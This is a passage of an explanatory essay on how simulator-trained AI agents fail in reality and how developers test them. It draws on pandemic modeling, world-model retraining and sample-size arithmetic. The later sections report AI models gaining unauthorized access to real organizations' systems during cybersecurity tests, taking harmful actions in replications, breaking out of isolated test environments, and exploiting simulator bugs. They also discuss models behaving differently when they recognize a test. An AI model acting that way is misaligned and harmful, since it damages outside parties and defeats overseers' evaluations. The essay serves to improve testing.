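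The analogy to pandemic modeling also fits some tasks better than others. Software that checks a mathematical proof applies the same rules even after an agent has found an easy way to satisfy them. When a task does depend on how people behave, the simulator may err in the opposite direction from the pandemic models. Voluntary caution made epidemics smaller than many models predicted, while real customers made the agent's work harder than the simulated ones did.

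### Logs that show only one action

Early case counts could not show whether R0 was 2 or 3, and so could not show what halving transmission would do. An agent's logs can have the same weakness. Suppose they record situations x, actions a and outcomes, and the agent always took the same action π(x) in a given situation. Take any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. Now define another model that ignores the action:

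h(x) = f(x, π(x))

Both models make the same prediction for every case in the logs, so they fit the logs equally well. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of predictor. If a support agent has always begun by asking for an order number, its logs don't show how customers would respond to a different opening.

The output of one released robot model seemed to depend very little on the action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave an average value of 0.603 to action sequences that succeeded and 0.601 to altered versions that failed. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions partway through, ran the altered versions, and trained the model on the results. The gap between the average values for success and failure grew from 0.002 to 0.282.

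Adding failures alone did much less. In a shorter comparison, 140 failures from altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124, compared with 0.014 for 140 ordinary failures by a robot policy. The two sets also differed in the kinds of failure they contained, so the shared starting points may not explain the whole difference.

The match with epidemics is close but not exact. A network can learn from similar situations in which the agent acted differently, so it doesn't have to ignore the action. A robotics laboratory can put the cup back and try something else, which a ministry can't do with an epidemic. A company can't repeat a conversation with the same customer, but it can vary the agent's behavior at random across customers. Greece's border-testing algorithm similarly collected missing information by continuing to test some travelers from groups with little data.

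### Correcting the simulator with real data

Of the lessons from pandemic modeling, correcting the model with real data has the strongest support. Kieto's loop continually retrained the world model, drawing a quarter of each batch from the agent's 100 most recent real games. The model's overestimate of fallen towers shrank from 79% to 16%. To measure the effect on the agent, Kieto froze the old and new world models and trained the same agent in each. The agent won 49.0% of real games after training in the old model and 58.2% after training in the new one.

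*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot-training method, World-VLA-Loop, that uses the same approach. It feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the simulator, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. The alternative is to keep the agent in situations the simulator can predict. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict limit discards useful experience, while a loose one admits situations the simulator can't predict.

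Even after retraining on new data, heroes in Kieto's world model died less than half as often as in the real game, and stuns, which briefly disable an opponent, occurred only 17% as often. The agent's play reflected these gaps. It was good at destroying towers, but it lost 3.3 heroes for every kill and seldom used stuns to set one up. Kieto suggests that an agent's skill is limited by how well its simulator represents each part of the game. This is an inference, because nobody has yet improved the simulation of stuns and checked whether the agent learns to use them.

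Staged deployment is the equivalent for an agent that deals with the public. A company releases the agent to a few users, measures how it does, corrects the agent or its simulator, and then expands the release. Kieto's results support the principle, but they come from a game where a bad policy harms nobody and feedback arrives quickly. Austin had to wait for hospital admissions, and a company may wait months to learn that customers have stopped coming back.

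### Where the comparison breaks down

AI agents search far more than ministries do. Kieto's agent, for example, trained on about half a billion simulated time steps. If errors were independent and normally distributed, raising the number of equally good policies from 1,000 to a million would raise the expected overestimate for the top-scoring policy only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. The greater danger is that a longer search is more likely to find an occasional huge error, such as a software bug that lets the agent score higher than any legitimate strategy would.

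Bugs matter less when the policy can only choose between stages of lockdown. An agent with more freedom can freeze an Atari game, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, or leave the simulator. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

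Developers have a large advantage over ministries because they can often test in reality quickly. Typical attempts on Hickok's real arm took between 38 and 197 seconds, depending on the system, so all 225 attempts needed roughly five hours of running time, plus the time to reset the table. Developers can also give two policies the same starting conditions and see both results, whereas a country sees only one of the possible outcomes.

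A language model may also recognize that it is in a simulation and act differently. The earlier formula for a simulator's error assumes that the policy behaves the same in the test as in reality. If it doesn't, a good test result can mislead even when the simulation is accurate in every respect that matters to the task. A lockdown rule can't cause this problem because it responds only to the numbers it receives.

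### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent can also treat a real system as a simulated one. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet.

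Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. After further tests, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the surroundings were real. In the most serious case, investigators reran Claude Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system.

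The mistakes in the other incidents varied. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its error, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

One possible explanation is that models learn in simulators that harming outsiders carries no penalty. Anthropic's evidence gives this only limited support. Its investigators found biased reasoning of this kind in some training transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments aimed at good behavior reduced it. The investigators found no single root cause.

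In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

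This kind of harm can occur without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too.

### What better testing costs

Developers keep a held-out simulator out of training and use it only to test the finished policy. They have to pay to build it and then avoid using it to choose between versions of the agent, because a policy picked for its score there will look better than it is. This happens even with real tests: one of Kieto's agents won 45% of the games used to select it and 34% of new ones.

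The easiest held-out simulator to build for a customer-service agent is the same test with a different language model playing the customer. It could reveal whether the agent has merely learned one model's habits. But most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tried were easier to deal with than people, so an agent that relies on cooperative customers could pass with nearly all of them. A better test would use a simulated customer with a different structure, which might withhold details until asked, give up after too many questions, or make false claims.

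For a robot, the held-out simulator could use lighter objects or a different physics engine. It could also keep time running while the agent computes. Hickok paused the simulator whenever the language model was working, and the real arm waited too, so even the test on the real arm couldn't show whether the agent would be fast enough for a moving conveyor belt.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. At about ten minutes a conversation, the pace Seshadri and colleagues planned for, 451 conversations take about 75 hours of people's time. Fewer trials give a less precise estimate. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 45 trials and about 2 with 500.

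Developers should also record how the agent fails. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some failures matter far more than others. Kieto's figures for kills and deaths would have shown the collapse coming, and Kieto suggests a few real games per update might be enough to track them.

Small samples provide little information about rare disasters. If 3,000 independent trials pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staged deployment can provide many more trials, but it delays the full release, and early users bear the harm from any failures. It is therefore a poor way to look for irreversible failures.

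Kieto's loop of retraining the simulator on the agent's own behavior cost only about $13 an hour to run and reached its best agent in about four hours. But the project played about 46,000 real games, some 38,000 of them to choose between versions of the agent. A surgical robot couldn't practice on that many patients. Kieto also used a penalty to keep each new agent close to the one that had done best in real games so far. This helped prevent the collapse, but it has the same drawback as the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used in PandemicSimulator.

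Trying alternative actions to see what happens requires a setting where failure is safe, and it can have side effects. The world model that Xu and colleagues repaired became better overall at telling failures from successes, but it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. In another set of tests, the same model also controlled the robot, and training it on altered grasping attempts cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 to 17. Training on a wider range of tasks raised that to 25.

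The 2026 incidents are a reason to physically isolate dangerous tests, regardless of the model's instructions. Anthropic believes the four incidents in its assessment would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation makes some tests less realistic, because the agent can't use live websites or services. Developers then have to build copies, and an agent may behave differently with a copy than with the original.
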